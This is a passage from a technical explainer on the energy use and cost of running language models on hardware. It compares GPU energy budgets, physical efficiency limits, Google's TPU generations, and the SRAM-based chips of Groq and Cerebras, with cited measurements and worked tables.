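The gigabytes of weights are again the model's size divided by the batch size. For Qwen2.5-7B on the GH200, whose GPU is from the same generation as the H200, the constant was 0.012 joules, a was 0.12 joules, b was 0.18 joules and P was 140 watts. Across 374 further runs, the formula's estimates came within 3.73% of the measured average for each setting. The error rose to as much as 29% when the formula left out the bytes and 35% when it left out the time. Niu and colleagues also counted the bytes the GH200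 read from HBM, which differed from the batching formula's estimates by less than 0.2% on average.

At 0.12 joules per gigabyte, each bit of the weights takes about 15 pJ, roughly twice the energy of an HBM read. The rest probably goes to moving the weights across the chip, although the coefficients come from a statistical fit rather than separate measurements of each component. The coefficients were almost the same on the newer GB300, while P rose to about 199 watts.

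Applying the Qwen coefficients to Llama 3.1 8B gives an approximate split of a GPU's real energy use. The one-user column assumes 230 tokens per second, the rate Taalas shows for an H200. The other column assumes 3,165 tokens per second, the rate implied by Verma's batch of 64.

| With 1,000 tokens of context | 1 user | 64 users |
|---|---|---|
| Constant per token, including arithmetic | 0.012 J | 0.012 J |
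| Weights | 1.91 J | 0.030 J |
| KV cache | 0.024 J | 0.024 J |
| Power that accrues with time | 0.61 J | 0.044 J |
| Total | 2.55 J | 0.11 J |

Both columns extrapolate beyond the data Niu and colleagues fitted, which covered batches of 4 to 32 and contexts of about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. The 64-user total is close to Verma's 0.091 joules. The one-user total is well below Verma's 4.03 joules, so the one-user column is less certain.

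### Does 80 to 90% of the energy go on moving data?

Critics of GPUs often make this claim, usually without naming a chip or a batch size. It resembles Dally's figure for simple processors, but his figure is for CPUs and includes the energy used to handle instructions.

On a GPU, memory's share of the energy depends on what is counted. In the budget, which counts only HBM reads and arithmetic, reads take over 99% with one user and 89% with 64 users and short contexts. Of everything the GPU board draws, reading the weights and the KV cache accounts for about 76% with one user and 49% with 64. Some of the energy that accrues with time is also due to memory, because the GPU is often waiting for it.

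The claim is roughly right for a GPU with a single user and too high for a busy one. It is also little help in estimating the savings from hardwired weights, which would save only the energy used for the weights. That is about three-quarters of the total for one user but 27% for 64 users. At 8,000 tokens of context, the same coefficients give 0.19 joules per token for the KV cache and 0.03 for the weights.

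### How measurements differ, and what they leave out

Published savings from batching vary widely because the baselines differ. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared handling one request at a time with ordinary serving on a server with eight H100s. Handling one request at a time used 6.6 times as much energy per token on average, with a range of 2.9 to 18.5 times, and took 33 joules per token for a 70-billion-weight model. *Understanding Efficiency* (2026) reports a 100-fold saving for Llama 3.1 8B, from 432 joules per request to about 4. Its baseline was a standard software library handling requests one after another, and in its best case a new request arrived every half second.

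Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, tested 46 models on H100 and B200 GPUs and found that larger batches cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. On one B200, Qwen 3 32B used 0.15 joules per token for chat in a batch of 512. For hard problems, where answers averaged about 7,000 tokens, a batch of only 128 fitted in memory and each token took 0.31 joules. Chat in a batch of 128 took 0.21 joules per token, so longer answers raised the energy per token even at the same batch size.

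The energy saved by using shorter numbers also depends on batch size. With 8 to 16 users, 8-bit versions of models used a median of 30% more energy than 16-bit versions, because converting between formats took extra work and the faster 8-bit multipliers were mostly idle. With 65 to 256 users, the 8-bit versions used a median of 11% less. Moving from the H100 to the B200 cut energy by a median of 35% at matched speeds.

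*The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that estimates based on rated power overstated the energy use of one small model by a factor of 4.1. Verma's H100, rated at 700 watts, drew 288 watts with 64 users, including the roughly 69 watts it draws when idle.

Joules per token can also mislead because the figure includes energy a request uses before its first output token. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) separates this fixed part, mostly prefill, from the energy of each decode step. The researchers ran a batch of 16 requests with 4,000-token prompts through a 1-billion-weight Llama model on an H200. Lengthening the answers from 10 tokens to 512 cut energy per output token from 7.46 joules to 0.72, while the energy for the whole batch rose fivefold. A benchmark with short answers therefore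 gives a higher figure per output token, because it divides the prompt's energy among fewer tokens.

Data centers also use energy outside the accelerator that board measurements miss. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured Google's servers and found that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules, in May 2025.

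| Where the energy went | Watt-hours per prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators at work | 0.14 | 58% |
| Host processors and their memory | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines kept ready for busy periods or failures | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 | 8% |

This figure is per prompt, and converting it to joules per token would require the number of tokens in a median prompt. On this split, a new chip that halved the accelerators' energy would cut the total by only about 30%. Changes to software and models saved far more between May 2024 and May 2025, when the energy of the median prompt fell 33-fold. Google attributes a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to keeping machines busier.

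### The limit for any computer

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information has a minimum cost in heat. A memory cell that held either a 0 or a 1 and now holds a 0 whatever came before has gone from two possible states to one. The lost information has to leave as heat of at least:

energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature (300 kelvin), the minimum energy to erase one bit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If every multiply-add in Llama 3.1 8B erased 1,000 bits, a high guess, the minimum for one token would be about 0.00000002 joules. The H100 with 64 users uses about 4 million times more energy per token.

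This limit applies only to steps that destroy information. A computer that kept enough information to run every step backward could in principle avoid this energy use, and *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) notes that no classical minimum is known for such reversible computing. AMD's Piledriver processors of 2012 applied a small part of this idea by recovering some of the energy in their clock signal, which cut their total consumption by 24%. Almost all the logic in today's chips still loses the energy stored in a transistor each time it switches.

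### The limit for conventional transistors

Ho and colleagues estimated how much further ordinary chips could go. They assumed digital circuits that lose their stored energy at each switch, which rules out reversible and analog computing, and a processor with separate memory, which rules out computing inside the memory. The energy of one operation then has two main parts:

energy = transistor switches × energy per switch + wires charged × energy per wire

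The estimate starts from a multiplier for 4-bit numbers, which needs about 300 transistors. Only about a tenth of a chip's transistors typically switch in any one cycle, so the lowest plausible count is 30 switches per operation. The upper figure, for a chip with more control logic, is 3,000. The assumed energy per switch is 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, well above Landauer's minimum, because a transistor that stored only that minimum would often flip by accident. The assumed wire lengths are 12.5 to 190 nanometers, with voltages of 0.1 to 0.6 volts.

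Sampling at random from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. If a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a four-bit one, this limit is about 200 times the H100's efficiency at full speed. The one-standard-deviation range for that multiple is roughly 40 to 1,000.

That estimate covers arithmetic and the short wires inside the arithmetic unit, but not reading weights from another chip. It therefore describes only part of the distance between a real GPU and the limit:

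| One token from Llama 3.1 8B | Joules |
|---|---|
| H100 with one user, measured by Verma | 4.03 |
| H100 with 64 users, measured by Verma | 0.091 |
| H100 with every multiplier busy at full rated power | 0.011 |
| 7-nanometer multiply-adds alone | 0.0026 |
| Ho and colleagues' central limit for transistors | 0.000055 |
| Landauer's limit at 1,000 erased bits per multiply-add | 0.00000002 |

With one user, the H100 uses about 360 times as much energy per token as it would with all its multipliers busy. With 64 users, it uses eight times as much. The one-user gap is larger than the 200-fold gap between a fully busy H100 and the transistor limit.

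### What specialization alone can reach

A specialized chip uses the same transistors as a GPU, so it cannot lower the energy of each switch and can only avoid switches and wires that the task does not need. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 uses about ten times as many transistors per 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier, even after they set aside two-thirds of the chip for other work. A busy H100 also uses about four times as much energy as the 7-nanometer multiply-adds alone, which suggests a similar overhead.

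If a chip eliminated the weight reads as well as the overhead, only the arithmetic and the KV cache would still use energy, about 0.01 joules per token in the budget with 1,000 tokens of context. That is about 400 times less than Verma's H100 uses with one user, but only about nine times less than the same GPU uses with 64 users. With 8,000 tokens of context, the cache alone takes 0.056 joules per token if it stays in HBM, and the chip would use only about five times less energy than a GPU with 64 users.

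No real chip would reach these figures, because each layer's results still have to travel across the die to the next layer. Stacking memory on the processor would cut the remaining energy spent reading the cache about tenfold, but a programmable chip could use stacked memory too. In a batch of 64 with 1,000 tokens of context, reading both weights and cache from stacked memory would take about 0.002 joules per token, less than the multiply-adds take.

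## Google's TPU: data that flows through a grid of multipliers

Google's TPU fixes only matrix multiplication in hardware. It uses a systolic array, a grid of small cells that each multiply, add, and pass their results straight to neighboring cells. H. T. Kung and Charles Leiserson described such arrays in 1980, and the name comes from the pumping of a heart, which the steady movement of data resembles. The Chip Letter's *Google's First Tensor Processing Unit* uses a 2 by 2 grid to show that feeding in the inputs in the right order is enough to produce the answers.

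### One multiplication, cycle by cycle

Suppose a layer has four weights, with 1 and 2 in the top row of the matrix and 3 and 4 in the bottom row. Two tokens pass through it, with the vectors (5, 6) and (7, 8):

(5, 6) becomes (5×1 + 6×3, 5×2 + 6×4) = (23, 34)

(7, 8) becomes (7×1 + 8×3, 7×2 + 8×4) = (31, 46)

The chip first loads the weights into a 2 by 2 grid, in the same positions as in the matrix. They stay there while the inputs move from left to right and the sums move down. The first number of each vector enters the top row. The second number enters the bottom row one cycle later, so it arrives with the sum from the cell above.

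| Cycle | Top left (weight 1) | Top right (weight 2) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5×1 = 5 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 7×1 = 7 | 5×2 = 10 | 5 + 6×3 = **23** | – |
| 3 | – | 7×2 = 14 | 7 + 8×3 = **31** | 10 + 6×4 = **34** |
| 4 | – | – | – | 14 + 8×4 = **46** |

The four answers, in bold, leave through the bottom of the grid. The chip did eight multiplications and read eight numbers from on-chip memory (four inputs and four weights). A processor that fetched both numbers for every multiplication would have made 16 reads, plus more for the partial sums.

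The saving grows with the size of the grid. In a grid 256 cells wide, each input is used in 256 multiplications as it crosses, so reading 256 inputs per cycle keeps 65,536 multipliers busy. Engineers call this design weight-stationary, and Telesens' *Understanding Matrix Multiplication on a Weight-Stationary Systolic Architecture* explains that it gets the highest possible throughput from the lowest possible memory bandwidth.

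That holds only while the weights stay in the grid. A model has far more weights than the grid has cells, so the chip has to keep swapping weights in and out. The grid cuts traffic inside the chip, but the chip still has to load weights from off-chip memory as often as a GPU does, so decode on a TPU needs large batches too.

### The first TPU and its rivals

In 2013 Google estimated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centers to handle the speech recognition. Its engineers then designed, built and deployed an inference chip in 15 months, aiming for ten times better cost-performance than GPUs. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the chip. It had a 256 by 256 grid of 8-bit integer multipliers, which could perform up to 92 trillion operations per second, and 28 megabytes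 of on-chip memory. The model's weights were stored in ordinary DRAM that delivered 34 gigabytes per second.

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with two chips that Google had installed in the same years, an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and one of the two dies on Nvidia's K80 GPU card. They ran six programs that represented 95% of Google's neural-network inference at the time. On average, weighted by how much Google used each program, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as the GPU.

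| TPU's performance per watt relative to | Counting the host server's power | Leaving out the host server's power |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Haswell CPU | 17 to 34 times | 41 to 83 times |
| Nvidia K80 GPU | 14 to 16 times | 25 to 29 times |

The two ends of each range come from different ways of averaging results across the six programs. The well-known "30 to 80 times" figure comes from the right-hand column, which excludes the host server's power.

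The CPU also ran most of the programs in floating-point arithmetic. Switching one program to 8-bit integers made the CPU about 3.5 times as fast, and Jouppi and colleagues calculate that the same speedup on all six would cut the 41-to-83 range to between 12 and 24. The TPU would still have a large advantage, but much of the original range came from using 8-bit integers, which a CPU can do too.

The TPU also lost less throughput than the K80 when it had to respond within a time limit. One program had to answer 99% of requests within 7 milliseconds. To meet that limit, the K80 had to run batches of 16, which gave it only 37% of its maximum throughput. The TPU met the limit with batches of 200 and reached 80% of its maximum. Jouppi and colleagues credit the TPU's simple design, which had no caches or other features that speed up the average request but make the slowest ones hard to predict.

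### Memory bandwidth limited the first TPU too

Memory bandwidth limited the speed of four of the six programs, leaving most of the multipliers idle. At 34 gigabytes per second, the chip took about 1,350 clock cycles to fetch enough weights to fill the grid. The grid could then process one input vector per cycle, so each set of weights had to serve about 1,350 vectors to keep the multipliers busy. The program with the 7-millisecond deadline supplied 200 vectors per set of weights, enough to keep the multipliers busy about 15% of the time, and the engineers measured 12.7%.

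Google also modeled other designs. Quadrupling the memory bandwidth made the six programs three times as fast on average, while quadrupling the clock speed made little difference. A 512 by 512 grid was slightly slower than the 256 by 256 one, because real matrices left more of it unused. One program used 600 by 600 matrices, which the smaller grid covers in nine steps lasting 18 microseconds in total. The larger grid needs only four steps, but each takes four times as long, so they last 32 microseconds in total.

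The TPU averaged only 23% of its peak performance across the six programs, yet it was far faster than its rivals. Multipliers for 8-bit integers are small and cheap, so Google lost little by leaving most of them idle. Critics complain about idle arithmetic units on today's GPUs, but these likewise raise the cost per token only if the idle units are expensive.

### Memory, training and larger groups of chips

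Google fixed the bandwidth problem in its next design, the 2017 TPU v2, by using HBM, which raised memory bandwidth about 20-fold. TPU v2 could also train models, and direct links joined 256 chips into one machine, which Google calls a pod.

| | First TPU (2015) | TPU v2 (2017) | Ironwood (2025) | TPU 8i (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, trillion operations per second | 92 (8-bit) | 46 (16-bit) | 4,614 (8-bit) | 10,100 (4-bit) |
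| Off-chip memory | 8 GB DRAM | 16 GB HBM | 192 GB HBM | 288 GB HBM |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 34 | 700 | 7,300 | 8,601 |
| On-chip memory | 28 MB | 32 MB | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Chips in the largest pod | – | 256 | 9,216 | 1,152 |

From TPU v2 to Ironwood, memory bandwidth rose about tenfold, but peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic rose 50-fold. The memory wall therefore applies to TPUs as much as to GPUs. Erdil's formula for short conversations gives a best batch size of about 316 users on Ironwood, compared with 206 on the H200 at 16 bits.

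### Why Google kept the chip programmable

An accelerator takes two to three years to design, manufacture and deploy, and models can change completely in that time. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) traces this change in Google's workload. In 2016, simple stacks of weight matrices made up 61% of the work, and recurrent networks, which read text one step at a time, made up 29%. The transformer did not exist yet, but it accounted for 21% of the workload fifteen months after its publication and 74% by 2026, when recurrent networks had fallen below half a percent. A chip with the popular architectures of 2016 built in would have been of little use a few years later.

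The TPU has remained useful because all these models multiply matrices. Software decides the order of operations and when to move data between memories. Jouppi and colleagues report that every training TPU from v2 through Ironwood has the same basic layout.

The control logic that made the first TPU programmable also took up only 2% of the die, while multipliers and other arithmetic filled 30% and data buffers 37%. Removing the instructions would have freed almost no space, so the savings from a more specialized chip have to come mainly from how it stores and moves data.

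A fixed-size grid wastes capacity when a matrix is narrower than the grid, because the software pads the matrix with zeros and the cells that multiply zeros contribute nothing. Each attention head in Llama 3 8B works with 128 numbers, half the width of Ironwood's grid. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) explains that this limits the attention multiplications to 50% of the grid's capacity. For gpt-oss, with 64 numbers per head, the limit is 25% unless programmers write special code to pack the data more tightly. GPUs lose little on such models because their matrix units are much smaller.

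### The newest TPUs and Google's efficiency figures

In April 2026 Google announced its eighth generation of TPUs, for the first time as two differently designed chips, the TPU 8t for training and the 8i for inference. Both can run either kind of work. The 8i has 384 megabytes of on-chip memory, three times as much as Ironwood. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google sized this memory for the KV cache of reasoning models, so that the data in active use stays on the chip. Llama 3.1 8B's cache at 16 bits would fill it after about 2,900 tokens, so for long conversations this can only work if many chips share the cache.

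The 8i also has a new network. Data crossing a group of 1,024 chips passes through at most 7 links, down from 16 in the older layout. That should raise per-user speed when a model runs on many chips.

*Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) claims that the 8i delivers up to 80% better performance per dollar than Ironwood, particularly for large mixture-of-experts models at high per-user speeds, and up to twice the performance per watt. The baseline for both figures is Google's previous chip, so they don't show how the 8i compares with a GPU. Memory bandwidth rose only 18%, so part of the gain probably comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which Ironwood lacks.

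Google's efficiency figure for Ironwood has a similar weakness. Jouppi and colleagues put its peak performance per watt of rated power at about 29 times that of TPU v2, but this compares Ironwood's 8-bit speed with TPU v2's 16-bit speed. With 16-bit arithmetic on both chips, the figure is about 15 times. Peak figures also don't account for memory limits.

In November 2026 Google added the TPU 8tx and 8i Max, which Vahdat (2026) describes in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*. The 8i Max combines two chips for long-context work. Both are due in 2027, according to Slashdot's *Google Unveils Two New Specialized AI Chips* (2026). Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, already lists them and marks the 8t and 8i as "coming soon", so Ironwood is the newest TPU for which outside measurements exist.

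### Against a modern GPU

Ibarra and colleagues compared Ironwood with Nvidia's B200 and B300 on Qwen3.5 397B, a mixture-of-experts model, with 8-bit numbers on all three. At 100 tokens per second per user, they estimate these costs per million tokens of input and output together:

| Chip | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|
| Ironwood | $0.181 |
| B200 | $0.222 |
| B300 | $0.276 |

Ironwood's advantage comes mostly from a lower estimated cost per hour. At most settings it produced fewer tokens per second than the GPUs. At 20 tokens per second per user it was about 5% faster than either GPU and, with its lower hourly cost, produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200, though users waited longer for the first token. Nvidia kept the lead with 4-bit numbers, which its GPUs handle directly and Ironwood doesn't, but using them reduced quality somewhat.

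Results were similar for long agent sessions, where reading the KV cache dominates. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*, found that on the model GLM-5.2 Ironwood delivered 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as the B200, B300 and AMD's MI355X when all four chips used 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's chips still delivered more tokens per dollar with 4-bit numbers than Ironwood did with 8-bit. On Qwen3.5, however, Ironwood's 8-bit results roughly matched the 4-bit results of Nvidia's GB300.

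The first TPU's 15-fold speed lead over a GPU, Nvidia's K80, has disappeared because GPUs changed. The K80 die could do at most 2.8 trillion operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic. The P40, a data-center GPU that Nvidia released soon afterward, could do 47 trillion in 8-bit arithmetic. Reuther and colleagues note that Nvidia's recent GPUs have larger matrix engines and that AMD has improved its own. Their survey also lists about 30 tensor accelerators, the category that includes the TPU, from companies such as Amazon, Intel and Tesla.

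Specialized matrix hardware is now an ordinary commercial product. Google has nearly 100 TPU customers, some of which run the chips in their own data centers, and Ibarra and colleagues report that Anthropic has committed to more than a million Ironwood chips. A new design that only multiplies matrices efficiently would give these buyers nothing new. To justify giving up flexibility, it has to outperform a well-batched TPU or GPU, rather than just a CPU.

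Google may be trying this itself. *Google reportedly developing 'Frozen v2' chip with Gemini's architecture* (James, 2026) describes a server chip with part of the architecture of Google's Gemini model etched into the silicon. Engineers reportedly expect it to produce 6 to 10 times as many tokens per watt as the latest TPUs. An earlier version of the project would also have built Gemini's weights into the chip.

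## Groq and Cerebras: keeping all the weights on the chip

Groq and Cerebras, two startups founded about a decade ago, store the weights in SRAM on the processor die instead of in HBM, so decode doesn't wait for off-chip memory. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, co-wrote Google's paper on the first TPU. Both companies kept their chips programmable, so a customer can load any model that fits. Fitting a model is difficult because SRAM takes up so much chip area per bit.

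### Groq's timetable

A GPU makes many decisions while a program runs. Caches keep copies of data that the program may need again, and circuits called arbiters decide which of two units may use a wire first. Both make the timing vary, so other units sometimes have to wait. *Think Fast* (Abts, Ross and colleagues, 2020) describes a Groq chip with no caches or arbiters. Its compiler, which translates a model into instructions, decides in advance when every number moves, down to the clock cycle.

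Each column of the chip contains one kind of unit: memory, matrix multipliers, vector arithmetic, or switches that rearrange data. Numbers flow sideways through the columns, one step per clock cycle, while instructions travel up each column. A unit takes numbers from a passing stream, works on them and puts the result on a stream for the next unit. Abts and colleagues compare this to workers at a conveyor belt.

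Suppose the chip has to add two lists of 320 numbers, X and Y. An ordinary processor would loop through the lists, loading two numbers, adding them and storing the sum each time. The Groq chip needs four instructions: read X, read Y, add, and write the result. If X sits 4 steps from the adder and Y sits 10 steps away, the compiler schedules the read of Y six cycles earlier. The two lists then reach the adder together, so no circuit has to check whether the data have arrived.

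The Groq chip's instruction circuits take up less than 3% of the chip, so removing them would save little, as with the first TPU. The larger gain comes from keeping the weights in SRAM on the chip. The chip can load 409,600 weights from SRAM into its multiplier grids in under 40 cycles, so it has to use each set of weights on only about 40 input vectors to keep the multipliers busy. The first TPU, which fetched its weights from ordinary DRAM, had to use each set on about 1,350.

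Fixed timing also made the chip's speed predictable. After running ResNet-50, an image-recognition model, the engineers calculated the speeds of two larger versions without running them. The chip ran ResNet-50 at 20,400 images per second, processing them one at a time. That was about 2.5 times the rate of Google's third TPU with large batches. But Groq gave up some possible savings to keep the timing fixed, such as skipping multiplications by zero, which would make the chip's speed depend on the data.

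ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights. At 8 bits each, they take up roughly a tenth of the chip's 220 mebibytes (231 million bytes) of SRAM. Llama 3 8B has over 300 times as many weights.

### Cerebras's wafer

Chipmakers print many copies of a chip on a round silicon wafer and cut them apart. The printing equipment can expose an area of at most about 26 by 33 millimeters at once, which limits the size of an ordinary chip. Cerebras leaves the wafer in one piece and runs wiring across the gaps between these areas, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026) explains. Its current chip, the WSE-3, covers 46,225 square millimeters and has 900,000 small cores, according to Cerebras's 2026 stock prospectus. Nvidia's B200 has about 1,600 square millimeters of processor silicon.

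*Benchmarking the Performance of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) describes the previous version, the WSE-2. Each core has 48 kilobytes of SRAM beside its arithmetic circuits, and memory takes about half the silicon. A router in each core passes small packets of data to the four neighboring cores along routes set by software. A core computes when data reach it and skips zeros, which makes the wafer a dataflow machine in the sense of the first section. Groq's compiler instead schedules each instruction for a particular cycle.

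Every wafer has some defects, and a single one can ruin an ordinary chip. A simple model gives the share of chips with no defects:

share without defects = e^(−chip area × defects per unit of area)

At 0.1 defects per square centimeter, a common assumption for a mature manufacturing process, about 45% of 800-square-millimeter chips would have no defects. A wafer-sized chip would have about 46, so practically no wafer would be defect-free.

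Cerebras allows for defects by building more cores and links than it needs and routing data around the broken ones. Each core measures only about 0.05 square millimeters, so 46 defects would disable roughly 46 of 900,000 cores. GPU makers also switch off faulty cores, but their cores are much larger, so each defect wastes more silicon.

The arithmetic suggests that lost cores add little to the cost of Cerebras's chip, although Stratechery argues that the difficulty of getting good wafers raises it greatly. Other problems that Cerebras says in its prospectus it had to solve probably add more, including how to power so large a chip, package it without cracking it, and cool it evenly.

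### How many chips a 70-billion-weight model needs

At 8 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 70 gigabytes. The table compares the memory of both companies' chips with that of two Nvidia GPUs, the H200 and the newer Rubin. The Rubin and Groq 3 figures come from 3DTested.

| Chip | Memory for weights | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Chips needed for 70 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
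| Groq, first chip (2020) | 0.23 GB SRAM | 60 | 304 |
| Groq 3 (2026) | 0.5 GB SRAM | 150 | 140 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB SRAM | 21,000 | 2 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB HBM | 4.8 | 1 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB HBM | 22 | 1 |

These counts are minimums because they leave no room for the KV cache. Llama 3 70B's cache grows by 327,680 bytes per token at two bytes per number. Two Cerebras wafers would have 18 gigabytes left after storing the weights, enough for 54 users with 1,000 tokens of context each or 6 users with 8,000. A conversation of 100,000 tokens needs 33 gigabytes and would not fit. On first-generation Groq chips, each user with 8,000 tokens of context would need another 11 or 12 chips.

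The number of chips sets a high minimum cost. Suppose a first-generation Groq chip costs 25 cents an hour to own and run, and each user receives 500 tokens per second. Both numbers are invented. The H200 columns use SemiAnalysis's estimate of $1.22 an hour and assume the GPU reaches its full memory bandwidth, which makes its results look better than they would be in practice. All users have 1,000 tokens of context, and both chips store their weights in 8 bits.

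| Users at once | Groq chips needed | Groq cost per million tokens | H200 cost per million tokens | H200 speed per user (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 305 | $42 | $4.97 | 68 |
| 10 | 318 | $4.42 | $0.52 | 66 |
| 100 | 446 | $0.62 | $0.07 | 47 |
| 1,000 | 1,724 | $0.24 | $0.05 (five GPUs) | 35 |

An operator with one user would pay $76 an hour for the Groq system and $1.22 for the GPU. Sharing the system among more users spreads the cost of storing the weights, but each new user needs a cache that fills 1.4 chips. The cache alone costs about 20 cents per million tokens, so on these assumptions the Groq system never becomes as cheap as a busy H200. With 8,000 tokens of context, the cache would cost about $1.58 per million tokens.

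In return, each user gets answers 7 to 14 times as fast. Erdil estimates that a service twice as fast is worth up to eight times the price. If that holds for speedups this large, some customers would pay five to nine times as much per token. The SRAM system would still lose the customers who care mainly about price.

### How fast the chips are for one user

In August 2025 Cerebras claimed 3,000 tokens per second for one user on gpt-oss-120b. That is 16 times the 188 that Signal65 measured on an H200, and it roughly matches the company's prospectus, which claims speeds up to 15 times those of leading GPU systems.

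Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI services, independently tested a rack of 256 Groq 3 chips, hardware that Nvidia now owns. The test used Gemma 4 31B, a 31-billion-weight model from Google. Nvidia reports a median of 3,431 tokens per second with 100,000 tokens of context and 3,382 with 10,000. The longer context did not slow the output, whereas it usually does on a GPU.

Nvidia says this is four times as fast as the nearest alternative, which would put the competitor at roughly 860. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute at Hot Chips* (2026) says the competitor is probably Cerebras's CS-3, the system built around the WSE-3. However, StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* notes that Nvidia measured its figure on a private system before release, while the competing figures came from public services with paying customers. The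 fourfold lead may shrink when the Groq system also has to share its capacity among customers.

The result probably also depends on speculative decoding, or drafting tokens ahead. The same Groq system was faster on a set of coding questions, with a median of 4,767 tokens per second and more than 5,500 on a fifth of the tasks. Code is easier to predict, so drafting would speed it up more. A chip with fixed timing that produced one token per step would run at nearly the same speed on every text.

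### Why thousands of times the bandwidth gives about 15 times the speed

Cerebras says its WSE-3 has 2,625 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B200, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems files for an estimated $2 billion IPO* (2026). The speed advantage it claims over GPU systems is much smaller, at most about 15 times on most workloads. Erdil's 2024 comparison of Groq with Nvidia hardware also showed a speed advantage much smaller than the bandwidth advantage.

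Once the weights are in SRAM, reading them takes almost no time. If the Groq 3 rack stored Gemma 4 31B in 8 bits and read every weight once per token, it would need 106 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth to reach 3,431 tokens per second. That is less than 1% of the rack's 40,000 terabytes per second. Five Rubin GPUs have about 110 terabytes per second together, which would also be enough on paper.

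They would still be slower because of network delay. At 3,431 tokens per second, each token takes about 290 microseconds. A 60-layer model that needs four one-microsecond exchanges per layer would spend 240 of those microseconds on the network alone.

Nvidia explains that most of the delay in a small transfer comes before the data move, while the chips choose a link, synchronize and settle conflicts. On the Groq rack, the compiler extends the timetable from the 2020 paper across all 256 chips, assigning every transfer to a link and a clock cycle in advance. A chip therefore sends each piece of a result as soon as it is ready, and the receiving chip uses it in the cycle when it arrives.

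SRAM also gives good speed with small batches. By Erdil's formula for the best batch size, a Groq 3 chip needs only about 4 users to keep its multipliers busy at 8 bits, compared with 206 for the H200, so the operator can use the arithmetic fully without slowing each user down. But the rack must also have room for enough users' caches, and long contexts make that harder.

### Throughput per watt and per dollar

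Few independent figures exist for either company's tokens per watt or per dollar. Nvidia makes the strongest claim, projecting that Rubin GPUs paired with Groq racks will produce up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt as its earlier GB200 NVL72. Nvidia assumes a 2-trillion-weight model, 400,000 tokens of context and 400 tokens per second for each user, a speed at which the older GPUs do badly. It also projects up to 5 times the revenue per megawatt from Rubin GPUs alone and 10 times with Groq racks added. On those figures, half of that gain comes from the newer GPUs.

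According to ServeTheHome, GPUs remain the most efficient choice when users can accept slower output, and Nvidia's own charts show tokens per watt falling as operators move more of the work to the Groq chips.

Nvidia says that a Groq 3 rack can decode 11,000 tokens per second in total on Gemma 4 31B, enough for about three users at the record speed. As a rough comparison, Chung and colleagues measured 0.31 joules per token on one B200 for Qwen 3 32B, a model of nearly the same size, when it wrote long answers to hard problems. To match that energy per token, the whole rack could draw only 3.4 kilowatts, or about 13 watts per chip. Each chip performs 1.2 quadrillion operations per second, so it surely draws far more. The gap would be smaller if the rack reached 11,000 tokens per second at very long contexts, where the B200 would also use more energy.

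SRAM's read energy helps explain this. Reading Llama 3.1 8B's weights from a small SRAM takes about as much energy per token as reading them from HBM with a batch of 64. An SRAM chip therefore saves most of the weight-reading energy of a GPU serving one user, but almost none for a GPU running a full batch, unless the SRAM chip also reuses each weight for several users.

### Did models outgrow the chips?

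Ma and Patterson argue that SRAM alone is not enough. They say the approach was plausible when the two companies started, but language models soon outgrew the memory on the chip and both companies later had to add external DRAM. Ma and Patterson work at Google, whose TPUs use HBM, but the capacity figures support their argument. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights would need about 2,000 Groq 3 chips or 23 Cerebras wafers just to store the weights, without any KV cache.

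Neither company appears to have answered the paper directly. Their products are consistent with part of its argument, and they dispute the rest in public statements. Each Groq 3 rack has 12 terabytes of ordinary DRAM beside its 128 gigabytes of SRAM, according to Nvidia. When Cerebras trains very large models, according to Zhang and colleagues, it keeps the weights in an external memory unit and sends them to the wafer one layer at a time. This works well for training because each layer's weights, once sent, are used for a whole batch of text. In decode with few users, the same method would bring back the traffic that the wafer was meant to avoid.

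Cerebras justifies the design by arguing that communication limits AI more than calculation does, and that data moves far faster within a chip than between chips. In its prospectus, Cerebras also says, without giving figures, that its newer inventions are weakening the tradeoff between memory capacity and speed. Nvidia connects hundreds of Groq chips so that they work as one large memory. That solves the capacity problem, but an operator needs a great deal of hardware before serving the first user.

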